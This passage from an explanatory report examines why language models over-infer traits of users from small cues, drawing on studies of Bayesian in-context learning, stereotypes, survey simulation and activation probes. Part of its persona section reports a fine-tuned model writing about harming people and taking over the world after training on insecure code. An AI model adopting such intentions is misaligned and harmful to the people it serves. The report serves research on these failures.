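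Some evidence suggests that trained networks absorb starting shares in this way. *Universal priors* (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, on statistical estimation problems drawn from a known mixture. The network's answers came very close to the exact Bayesian answers for that mixture. But the problems were numerical, and the result doesn't show how many experts there are in any developer's collection of text. The 10% figure only illustrates how much the answer depends on the starting share.

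Even with so many experts in the training text, a model would reach 69% only by reacting to the word alone. If Maya's full clause has a likelihood ratio of 1, as in the earlier example, reading all of it leaves the probability of expertise at its starting value of 10%. If experts who mention psychology are a tenth as likely as non-experts who mention it to also mention running a bakery, the bakery alone would lower the probability from 69% to about 18%.

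The account explains why a model would guess Maya's type, but a good enough predictor with the right starting shares would guess that she had done some study. For the model to write "your expertise in psychology" instead, something else has to go wrong. The starting shares may be off, the model may give too little weight to the words around the cue, or it may write a less likely continuation as though it were certain.

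### One type, many traits

A type is useful for prediction because it carries information about many things at once. This table is invented, like the others. Its last two columns are averages over the three types, weighted by their shares before and after the word "psychology".

| Claim about the person | Experts | Some study | No link | Before the word | After the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
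| Gives sound advice on behaviour (skill) | 80% | 20% | 5% | 7% | 27% |
| Listens patiently (temperament) | 70% | 50% | 40% | 41% | 51% |
| Reads books about the mind (taste) | 90% | 60% | 10% | 15% | 55% |

Maya's biography doesn't mention advice, patience or books, yet one word makes all three claims more probable. The claims also tend to be true or false together. Even if the traits are unrelated among people of the same type, the chance that all three are true of one person rises from about 1% to 12%, whereas multiplying the three separate probabilities would give less than 8%. The difference arises because all three traits depend on whether the person is an expert. An expert probably has all of them, and a non-expert probably has none of them.

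This could be why over-inference often reads like a character sketch. A reply that credits Maya with expertise may also call her perceptive and suggest a book on attachment theory. These details all derive from the same word, so their agreement adds no evidence, though they would seem to confirm one another to someone who doesn't know her. The number of such claims depends on which traits go together in the training text, and those associations may be false.

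### Do models really compute this?

Xie and colleagues tested their account on GINC, an artificial dataset with about ten million tokens (word-like units) in 1,000 documents. Each document came from one of five hidden concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each step. The researchers trained small transformers to predict this text, then gave them prompts containing up to 64 examples that shared a concept. Accuracy rose with both the number of examples and their length. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 of the longest examples, accuracy rose from 60% with four layers to 85% with sixteen.

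In further experiments on GINC, extra examples in the prompt did not help when every training document had the same concept. In-context learning also failed when the training text contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. The variety of hidden concepts therefore mattered, and varied text alone was not enough. The networks also failed on prompts built from five concepts absent from training. By analogy, a model might do badly with a person who fits none of the types it has learned, but GINC contains no people, so the experiment can't show what a language model would say about such a person.

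Xie and colleagues also prove that, as examples accumulate, the right concept becomes more probable than the others, if each example carries enough information to tell them apart. Maya's biography is a single short example, so the starting shares still strongly affect the result. This is why the share of experts in the training text could matter so much.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a stricter test. They gave small transformers problems for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer at every step. In one, a hidden rule matched twenty inputs one-to-one with twenty outputs. The network saw one pair at a time and had to spread its prediction evenly over the outputs not yet used. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such matchings and the network trained on 100,000, so it couldn't have memorised them all. Its uncertainty matched the exact answer to within a few thousandths of a bit. The result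 shows that a transformer can learn this kind of inference, but Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks in which evidence arrives step by step, and for natural language there is no exact answer to check against.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) dispute that large language models behave this way. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, they used a test based on the martingale property. A Bayesian reasoner who expected tomorrow's evidence to raise an estimate would have raised it already. So if a Bayesian model keeps generating data and adding it to its own input, its predictions should not drift, on average, in any direction. In three experiments, they found violations of this property and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

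Their tasks were artificial, such as generating random numbers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions, having Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row. Its average prediction drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues think this partly defends the Bayesian view, although they note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The later stability doesn't help Maya much, because her assistant will normally answer once, at the stage where the drift was largest.

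Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to her case in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. They gave pretrained models a cue about a speaker, such as "I prefer reading social observers", and measured how far it moved the odds that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. They compared this shift with the model's own likelihood ratio, which is the probability it assigned to the cue coming from an Austen reader divided by the probability it assigned to the cue coming from a Shakespeare reader. Across five families of models, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was generally higher in larger models.

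All the models shifted their probabilities too little. For the models that Imran and colleagues tabulate, the average shift in the log odds was between 30% and 48% of the expected one. At the 46% they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a likelihood ratio of 20 would have the effect of a ratio of about 4, and the word "psychology" would raise a 1% chance of expertise only to about 4%. This counts against the simplest explanation of over-inference, that models overreact to cues. But a model's likelihood ratios could themselves be exaggerated, and the test wouldn't detect this because it takes the ratios from the model. Imran and colleagues also tested only pretrained models with at most about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), not assistants, and they are unsure why the shifts were so small.

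Newer models can do much better when they write out their reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on identifying animals in a game of twenty questions and classifying invented proteins from experimental results. Without written reasoning, every model ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian calculation did. With reasoning switched on, the newer models calculated the protein probabilities almost perfectly, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact calculation throughout.

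In the protein task, however, the models received the starting probabilities and a full description of how each experiment worked. Maya's assistant doesn't have figures for how often experts and bakers write about psychology, and a request for help with a notice gives it no reason to calculate the probability that she is an expert. Filbry and colleagues also found that probabilities given in separate conversations often contradicted one another, even when the same models were mostly consistent within a single conversation. An assistant could therefore judge Maya likely to be an expert in one chat and unlikely in the next.

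Good answers don't prove that a model works through the steps in the formula. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), a paper on inferring a user's preferences, points out that many different sets of beliefs lead to the same choice. A model could therefore choose as a Bayesian would without holding the corresponding beliefs. In Maya's case, it is probably safest to treat the formula as a rough description of the model's behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* argues that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only approximates Bayesian inference.

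### The same inference about the assistant itself

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues applies the latent-type idea to the character that a language model plays. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that input. Training on the example should then make the assistant more like that character in general, including in situations the examples don't cover. Experiments on this prediction test the language model's own character, so they are evidence only by analogy about the model's claims about Maya or anyone else.

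In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then wrote about wanting to harm people or take over the world. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds wrote that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Insecure code is more typical of a malicious or careless author than of a conscientious one, and old bird names are more typical of a Victorian than of a modern writer. On this reading, the model inferred a type of person from a narrow habit and then reproduced that type's other traits.

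Context changes the result, as it should if the model treats the examples as evidence. When the user in each training example explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious, because an obliging programmer would also have written it. The words "for a year" in Maya's biography should likewise change what "psychology" is evidence of.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured a similar effect without retraining the model. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 question-and-answer examples in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and measured how often its next answer fitted that persona. As examples were added, the probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. A Bayesian formula comparing the persona with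 its opposite predicted the model's behaviour in held-out conditions with a correlation of 0.98. Post-training discourages several of these personas, so they start from a low probability and may need dozens of examples before the model adopts them. It does not similarly discourage inferences from one line about a baker.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their persona account explains. They think the evidence is too weak for its strictest version, in which fine-tuning only reweights guesses about the author of a text. In one test, the user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails). When asked to continue the user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. A pure text predictor should have given the two about equal probability, as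 the pretrained version of the same model generally did across variants of the test. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could make the persona account less accurate.

In later experiments, described in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested how regularly a trait spreads. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one area, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave it in others, such as home repairs. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rates in the two areas fell close to a straight line that was roughly the same for all five models. When they used four models to predict the fifth, the line typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery. One exception was training on extreme sports examples, where unsafe medical advice increased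 much less steeply in one model than in the other four.

They also found that unsafe advice spread less if they updated only the last few layers of the network, even when the model had learned the original behaviour equally well. The examples were the same, so they implied the same things about the character. How far a trait spreads therefore depends partly on how the network learns it, which the latent-type formula leaves out.

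*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned assistants on short stories whose only characters were human. In one set, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets and never mentioned disliking them, but the character's body language hinted at the dislike. After training, the assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often when offered an alternative. It had picked up a trait that the stories only implied and expressed it through a kind of choice that they never showed.

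Assistants also picked up more from characters who resembled them. When helpful characters in the stories had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit. It also copied characters from elite universities more than otherwise identical characters from less prestigious ones. *Story Imprinting* suggests that this may conflict with the persona selection model, since none of the stories was about an AI. The result fits the broader idea of latent types better, because a habit seen in some helpful people spread to the assistant, another helpful character. A model would make a similar error about Maya if it gave her the habits of the psychologists in its training text because she shares one biographical detail with them.

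## How stereotypes in training text shape the guess

A model that gives Maya the habits of a psychologist has learned, mostly from text, which habits go with psychologists. But some traits appear together far more often in text than in life, and many common traits are hardly mentioned at all. Most research on the resulting stereotypes is about third parties, such as survey respondents and invented people, though an assistant would probably apply the same associations to its user.

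### What writers mention and what they leave out

Pretraining fits a model to how often words appear together in its training text. If writers often call psychologists perceptive, the model becomes more likely to predict "perceptive" in any passage about a psychologist, and somewhat more likely in one about someone who resembles a psychologist. This happens whether or not psychologists really are more perceptive than bakers.

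Writers also leave out whatever seems too ordinary to mention. Maya's biography says that she keeps bees but not that she owns a phone. Unusual traits can therefore be much more common in text than among people. As an invented example, suppose that 500 people in a population of 10,000 are gay or bisexual and the rest are heterosexual. If 20% of the gay and bisexual people state their orientation in a biography, but only 0.5% of the heterosexual people do, then 100 biographies describe someone as gay or bisexual and about 48 describe someone as heterosexual. Gay and bisexual people are 5% of this population but account for 68% of the stated orientations.

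Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, found a skew in this direction when they asked four models from 2024 to write profiles of invented people. Given only a man's name, GPT-4o mini assigned a minority sexual orientation in 93% of 500 profiles. For women's names, the figure was 89%. The researchers suggest that online text explicitly mentions LGBTQ identities more often than majority ones, and that people rating replies during post-training may have favoured those that included minorities. They can't separate these explanations because they tested only finished assistants, not their pretrained versions.

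### Frequent patterns crowd out rare ones

To trace an association to its source, researchers need both a model and its training text. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. When asked for famous homosexual marriages, OLMo included Barack and Michelle Obama. Its training text contained 15,446 mentions of heterosexual marriages and 4,045 of homosexual ones. When asked for outstanding black scientists, OLMo named white and Asian scientists. The training text contained 120,650 mentions of non-black people and 15,204 of black people.

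Zhang and colleagues use the term *knowledge overshadowing* for cases where a common condition in a request makes the model answer as if a rarer one weren't there. They present only five examples, all failures, so these illustrate a link with how often the conditions appear in training text but don't measure it.

Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence, because there they controlled the counts. They trained five models on made-up facts in which one kind of answer was between 10 and 100 times as common as another. They then measured how often a model gave the common answer to a question that called for the rare one:

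relative error rate = P(common answer | rare question) / P(common answer | common question)

In a task about the gender of a person in a short description, the rate for Mistral-7B rose from 51% to 75% as the imbalance grew from 10:1 to 100:1. The models had also seen the rare cases in training, so they were not simply guessing about something new to them.

In a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. Each tenfold increase in the imbalance between common and rare cases added about the same number of percentage points to the error rate. The error rate also rose with model size, and with the length of the whole input relative to the few tokens that distinguished the rare case from the common one.

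The effect of length could matter for Maya. "Studied psychology" is probably followed by a university or a degree more often than by "for a year", and only those three words mark her case as the rarer one. Her biography has fourteen words, so the ratio of total words to qualifying words is about 4.7. In a 300-word CV it would be 100, and if the same law held, a model would be more likely to respond as though she had a degree. But the artificial sequences had no meaning, whereas a language model has been trained on countless other sentences containing "for a year" and can use what it learned from them. The experiments therefore make it plausible that models neglect qualifiers, as models did when they dropped "basic" from Takano's résumés, but they don't show how often this happens.

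### Distinctive traits and common traits

Even a model with accurate counts could stereotype people if it gave too much weight to what sets a group apart. Psychologists call a trait *representative* of a group if it is much more common there than elsewhere. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, define this as

representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

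Their example is red hair among people of Irish descent. Most don't have it, but about 10% do, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide, so its representativeness is more than 5.

This ratio compares how often two groups of people have a trait, so it differs from the likelihood ratio for Maya's cue. The next table gives it for people who have studied some psychology. All the figures are invented. Those for books, advice and listening are the same as those used earlier for the types of people Maya might be.

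| Trait | Studied some psychology | No link to psychology | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsels people for a living | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Reads books about the mind | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Gives sound advice on behaviour | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Listens patiently | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Owns a phone | 97% | 97% | 1 |

Calling Maya a counsellor, the most representative trait, would be wrong for about 98% of people like her. She almost certainly owns a phone, the most common trait, but saying so is uninformative. Reading books about the mind is the only trait here that is both distinctive and more likely than not.

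A request for something "specific and personalized", as in MirageBench, favours traits with a high ratio because they make a description seem to fit one person. This can explain only part of the over-inference in MirageBench, since fabricated claims outnumbered stereotyped ones by about three to one.

### Profiles from a label or a name

The profiles Wang and colleagues collected contain some extreme examples of distinctive traits. Each profile gave a person's politics, religion, sexual orientation, social class and occupation. The prompt either stated a group, such as "Hispanic male", or implied one through a name, such as Jose. Most groups had 50 profiles for each type of prompt.

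Wang and colleagues looked for two kinds of bias. *Stereotype bias* is a consistent association between a group and a trait, and *deviation bias* is a gap between the generated profiles and real population figures. A model can have one without the other. When given only a name, GPT-4o mini described nearly everyone as liberal, which is far from the real distribution, but the error was much the same for every group. Command R+, by contrast, described 70% of people labelled male as conservative, but only 18% of those labelled female.

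The religions that GPT-4o mini chose depended heavily on the form of the cue:

| Group | Cue | Christian | Jewish | Muslim | Buddhist | Unaffiliated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Label | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | Name | 4% | 80% | 8% | 2% | 4% |
| Black | Label | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black | Name | 30% | 0% | 46% | 2% | 22% |
| Asian | Label | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 2% |
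| Asian | Name | 36% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 14% |

Buddhism is distinctive of Asian people in the United States, but most of them are not Buddhists. The label "Asian" produced a software engineer in 92% of profiles, while "Black" produced a community organiser in 64%. The model didn't always choose a distinctive trait. For people labelled "White" or "Black", it chose Christianity every time, which is the most common religion in both groups.

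The results for names are harder to explain by associations with the group as a whole. If a model used a fixed estimate of how many white Americans are Jewish, the share of people it described as Jewish would not rise from zero to 80% when a name replaced the label. The particular names probably had their own associations, and two of the other models often gave "rabbi" as the occupation of people with white names.

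A figure near 100% can arise even when the model gives that answer a much lower probability. If a model gives "Buddhist" a probability of 40% and every other religion a lower one, software that always picks the most likely word will write "Buddhist" every time. The request also required a religion for each person, while an assistant helping Maya with a notice can leave her religion out.

### Exaggerating the difference between parties

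Political surveys allow a closer comparison, because they record what members of each group actually think. Jeoung and colleagues took ten questions from a long-running American election survey, in which Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on scales for issues such as abortion and defence spending. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, to place each party on the same scales. They then estimated an exaggeration factor, γ (gamma), from

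predicted average = real average + γ × (real average − other party's real average)

A γ of zero means the prediction is accurate, and a positive γ means it exaggerates a real difference. Suppose that Republicans average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5. When human respondents placed the parties, their γ was 0.44, which would put the Republicans at about 4.9. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro had the highest value, 1.66, which would put them at about 6.2. On average, all six models exaggerated more than people did, though the models' results varied widely.

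Some of this apparent exaggeration may be accurate, because the models were placing "the Republican Party", and a party's platform can be further from the centre than its average supporter. But the human respondents answered the same question about the parties, so the difference between their γ and the models' is a fairer measure of exaggeration.

The evidence that representativeness causes the exaggeration is weaker. Jeoung and colleagues also tested whether predictions moved further from the real average when a party's most distinctive answers were more representative of it. On average, they did for Democrats in all six models but for Republicans in only four, and the spread around most of these averages was larger than the averages themselves. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, the average γ was lower than on the election questions in five of the six models and slightly higher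 in Qwen2.5-72B. One of the five, Llama 3 8B, understated the difference between the parties.

### One label and a whole set of opinions

Models can exaggerate each of a person's opinions separately, and they can also make all of those opinions follow from one label. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) studied both problems with newer models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They described real respondents to three US surveys to a model, giving each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The model then answered the survey questions as that person, and they compared its answers with the respondents' own.

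One survey had asked 622 online workers 14 questions about climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Another was the 2024 General Social Survey, with 856 respondents and 12 questions, and the third had asked 1,284 people about federal spending. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B answered all three surveys, while GPT-6.1-Sol answered only the first. In this table, 1 means that the simulated public matched the real one:

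| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

If people's opinions on climate policy and veterans' care had a correlation of 0.1, a ratio of 4.6 would raise it to 0.46. Two separate samples of real people gave ratios between 0.98 and 1.08 on this measure, so the difference is not due to chance.

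Bang and colleagues explain the pattern with research on public opinion going back to the political scientist Philip Converse in 1964. Most people form opinions issue by issue, and only those who follow politics closely tend to hold a consistent set. The models treated nearly everyone as if they held a consistent set. A party label is evidence of a person's opinions, as "psychology" is evidence about Maya, but the models inferred far too many opinions from it.

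GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, which suggests that stronger models don't automatically stereotype less. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-6.1-Sol gave all of a person's answers in one reply and could make later answers fit earlier ones, while the other two models answered each question separately. GPT-6.1-Sol also ran at a low reasoning setting.

The simulated people also overreacted to new information. In one experiment, short news items shifted real people's opinions on the topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's simulated people and 0.45 for Gemma's. This is compatible with the finding of Imran and colleagues that models shift their probabilities too little after a cue, because they compared the shifts with the model's own likelihood ratio rather than with the response of real people.

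### Why diversity and randomness did not help

Bang and colleagues tried to reduce stereotyping by reminding models that real people often hold mixed views and don't follow a single party line. The reminder lowered the correlation between unrelated issues by at most about 15%. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the ratio fell only from 4.6 to 4.1.

The reminder also reduced the spread of opinion within each party, which was already too small. Every simulated person received the same reminder, which contained nothing about who disagreed with their party or on what. The gap between the parties narrowed too, so the models seem to have moved many people towards the middle without making them more different from one another. In one case, all of Gemma's simulated people gave the same answer about whether an atheist should be allowed to teach.

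A warning about stereotypes looked more promising in experiments by Jeoung and colleagues, who used a score that rises as a model exaggerates a party's most distinctive answer. Explaining the representativeness heuristic to GPT-4 cut its score on the election questions from 115 to 27, but the same explanation raised Llama 3 8B's score from 11 to 17. The score also covers only one question at a time, so a model could improve on it and still base all of a person's opinions on their party.

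Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's less likely answers more frequent, lowers the correlations for a different reason. It adds unrelated random errors to the answers, which weaken any connection between them and also make the same simulated person answer differently when asked again. Bang and colleagues could check this because most of the online workers had answered the same questions again ten days later. Real people moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases, while Qwen's simulated people did so in 15% to 18% with the usual remedies, which included higher temperature, reminders and invented life stories. The simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as the real ones.

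When Bang and colleagues adjusted Qwen's probabilities to make its answers consistent again, the excess correlations returned. Gemma was more consistent to begin with, and raising its temperature hardly changed the correlations.

Varying the guess at random would be a poor remedy for Maya too. An assistant might call her an expert in one reply and a beginner in the next. Even if the share of replies calling her an expert matched the base rate, each of those replies would still be unsupported.

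Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each simulated person lasting differences. These were drawn at random from a fixed list and covered how closely the person followed politics, which values mattered to them, and on which issues they disagreed with their party. On the survey with the ten-day retest, this brought Qwen's consistency to 95% of the human level and made its correlations between unrelated issues close to those of real people. It worked less well with GPT-6.1-Sol, which applied a stated disagreement to every question on that issue.

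The differences did not extend to issues the description left out. When the description included departures on only three of the five issues, Qwen's simulated opinions on the other two were still 1.53 times as correlated with the rest as real people's were, compared with 1.55 for the basic descriptions. Similarly, telling an assistant that Maya never practised as a psychologist might not stop it from calling her a good listener. MirageBench gives some reason for more optimism, since models made somewhat fewer unsupported claims about people whose remarks clashed with a stereotype.

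### Which traits seem to belong together

Stereotypes also link personality traits to one another, such as kindness to cheerfulness. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared the links inside a model with those that people perceive. The data on people came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits counted as linked if characters who scored high on one also tended to score high on the other.

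To compare traits in the model, the researchers had Qwen 2.5-7B respond to everyday situations as someone at one end of a trait's scale, then as someone at the other end. They recorded its activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it runs, and treated the average difference between the two ends as the trait's direction. They counted two traits as close if their directions were similar.

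Across 385 scales, the closeness of traits in the model correlated at 0.77 with their closeness in the human ratings. The correlation was still 0.71 after Geng and colleagues removed comparisons between near-synonyms, so similar word meanings don't explain most of the match. Two broad dimensions accounted for 59% of the variation among the model's trait directions. One ran from ignorant and vague to knowledgeable and precise, and the other from cold and hostile to warm and friendly. Psychologists have found the same two dimensions, competence and warmth, in people's impressions of one another since the 1960s.

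If the model uses this structure when it writes about people, crediting Maya with knowledge would also make it more likely to call her diligent or precise. Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the structure this way, and they studied only one small model.

A model that closely matches human impressions isn't necessarily accurate about real people. Geng and colleagues point out that the ratings measure shared impressions, not anyone's true disposition. The volunteers may share mistaken beliefs about which traits go together, and a model that reproduced those mistakes would score higher for it. They were also rating fictional characters, whose traits may fit together better than Maya's because a novelist has good reason to make a character fit a recognisable type.

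The model's readings of individual characters were much less reliable than its overall map of traits. Geng and colleagues gave it lines of dialogue from 256 characters not used to build the trait directions. For a typical character, the model's profile across all the scales had a correlation of 0.33 with the volunteers' ratings. It misjudged characters whose manner of speaking hid their personality. For example, it rated Little John as cold and selfish because of his blunt lines, while the volunteers thought he was a warm companion.

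### Linda, Bob and base rates

Psychologists studied this kind of error in people long before anyone tested language models for it. In a well-known problem from 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

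Adding that Linda is a feminist makes the account of her more convincing, because it fits her description, but less likely to be true. Unsupported details about Maya have the same effect. In the earlier invented example, a person whose biography contained the word "psychology" had a 55% chance of reading books about the mind. The chance that the person did this and also listened patiently and gave sound advice was only 12%, though the fuller description would probably sound more like a real person.

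*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on new problems of the same form. One described Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent with a passion for preserving his cultural heritage. The models had to say whether Kai was more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also took part in cultural preservation organisations. Across 400 such problems, models generally made the logical error more often when the extra detail fitted the description than when it was unrelated.

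The models also did better when the wording was familiar. Jiang and colleagues showed them the Linda problem as a worked example before asking a new question. Changing the name in the example from Linda to Bob lowered every model's accuracy, although the logic was identical, so at least some of the models' success came from recognising a famous problem.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025, revised January 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave twelve models a set of classic psychology questions about judgement. Ten concerned beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Bini and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at identifying the statistical facts behind a question. But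 they used the psychologists' original questions, which may well have been in the models' training data along with the answers, so familiarity may also have helped.

Familiarity can't explain why the newer models in Filbry and colleagues' study did so well with invented proteins, but those models were given the base rates and asked for a probability. Neither was true of GPT-6.1-Sol when it exaggerated the influence of party, and an assistant helping Maya with a notice would be in much the same position.

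## What the network represents about the person

A reply shows only the guesses that a model has written down, so researchers examine the model's activations, which are its internal numbers, to find out what it inferred before writing. Geng and colleagues used activations to map personality traits. Most of this research concerns the user, though one study also covers job candidates.

### Reading a trait from the activations

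In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them while they talked to it. They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and four attributes of the user: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

To apply their method to Maya, the researchers add an unfinished sentence, "I think the education of this user is", to her message. The model splits the text into tokens and turns each one into a list of 5,120 numbers, which it updates at every layer, or stage of processing. The researchers record the numbers at the last token, where the model is about to predict the next word.

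A probe, which is a simple classifier, converts those numbers into a reading. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose there were only three numbers, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and a probe for a college education gave them the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. The weighted total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, which gives a 75% probability that the user went to college.

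Finding good weights takes many conversations with users whose education is known. Chen and colleagues couldn't find a suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate one. The education set had 4,500 conversations with users at three levels: some schooling, high school, and college or beyond. They used 80% of the conversations to find the weights that best separated the levels. On the other 900, the probes picked the right level 96% of the time.

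### Changing the activations

A probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses. Steering tests whether the model uses this information by changing the activations and checking whether the reply changes. Adding twice the probe's weights to the three numbers above gives 3.6, −0.4 and −0.3, which raises the total to 2.88 and the probe's estimated probability of a college education to 95%. The model then continues its computation from the altered numbers as if the text had produced them.

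Chen and colleagues steered the model in ten layers while it answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they generated replies for two contrasting kinds of user and asked GPT-4 to match the replies to the users. It matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with about 50% for guessing. In another example, steering changed a factual claim. The model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when steered towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available.

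Chen and colleagues steered the model most effectively with a second set of probes, trained on the last token of the user's own message, without the added sentence. For education, these probes were slightly less accurate than the first set (93% against 96%), but they steered successfully on all 30 questions, while the first set did so on 87%. The direction that predicts a trait most accurately is therefore not necessarily the one that affects replies most.

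### What the words alone give away

A user who asks about a pension is probably not a child. A probe can learn this from examples even if the model has never classified its user by age, because the activations must carry the topic in some form for the model to reply sensibly. Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked in a talk whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". In the talk's example, a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" and the probe classifies them as wealthy, but it may have detected either a wealthy person or only the mention of an expensive car.

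Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had used. Garg trained a classifier on the text alone, using the frequencies of single words, pairs of words and short runs of letters. It had no access to a language model, yet it did about as well as the probes:

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Probe | Wording alone | Wording alone, on another model's conversations |
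|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% | not available |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

All four probe scores are within the margin of error of the scores for wording. For the last column, Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. The lower scores suggest that it had learned GPT-3.5's writing habits as well as differences between users.

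The education result is particularly hard to trust. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 check the invented conversations, it couldn't determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it. But a classifier that counts words was right 97% of the time. The classifier had probably learned the stock phrases that GPT-3.5 writes when playing someone with little schooling, and the probes may have learned the same phrases.

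Chen and colleagues took the fact that accuracy generally rose from earlier to later layers as evidence that their probes detected more than wording. But the probes read only the last token, and little information from the rest of the conversation may have reached that token in the early layers. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth even if the probes detected only wording.

A small test with real people is also inconclusive. Nineteen volunteers talked to the chatbot, and after six turns the probes were right about their age group, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But all nineteen had degrees, and nearly all were under 35. If none was over 64, a dashboard that always showed "adult, female, college or beyond" would have been right 86% of the time.

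The invented users had to reveal their attributes through what they wrote, so high accuracy on these conversations doesn't show whether the model has a representation of its user. Garg does not conclude that it lacks one. A better test would use conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the user's attributes.

This objection applies less to the steering results, because moving the activations in a certain direction changed the replies, an effect that no classifier of the text could show. But the results don't show that the same direction was already affecting the model's replies to a particular user, or that it represents a person. Steering towards low socioeconomic status might work much like adding the word "cheap" to the question.

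One volunteer's experience suggests a closer link between the probe's readings and the chatbot's ordinary replies. He had not mentioned his gender, and the chatbot kept recommending dresses for a party. The dashboard showed that the probe had classified him as female, which was wrong but consistent with the recommendations.

### Users who never state their group

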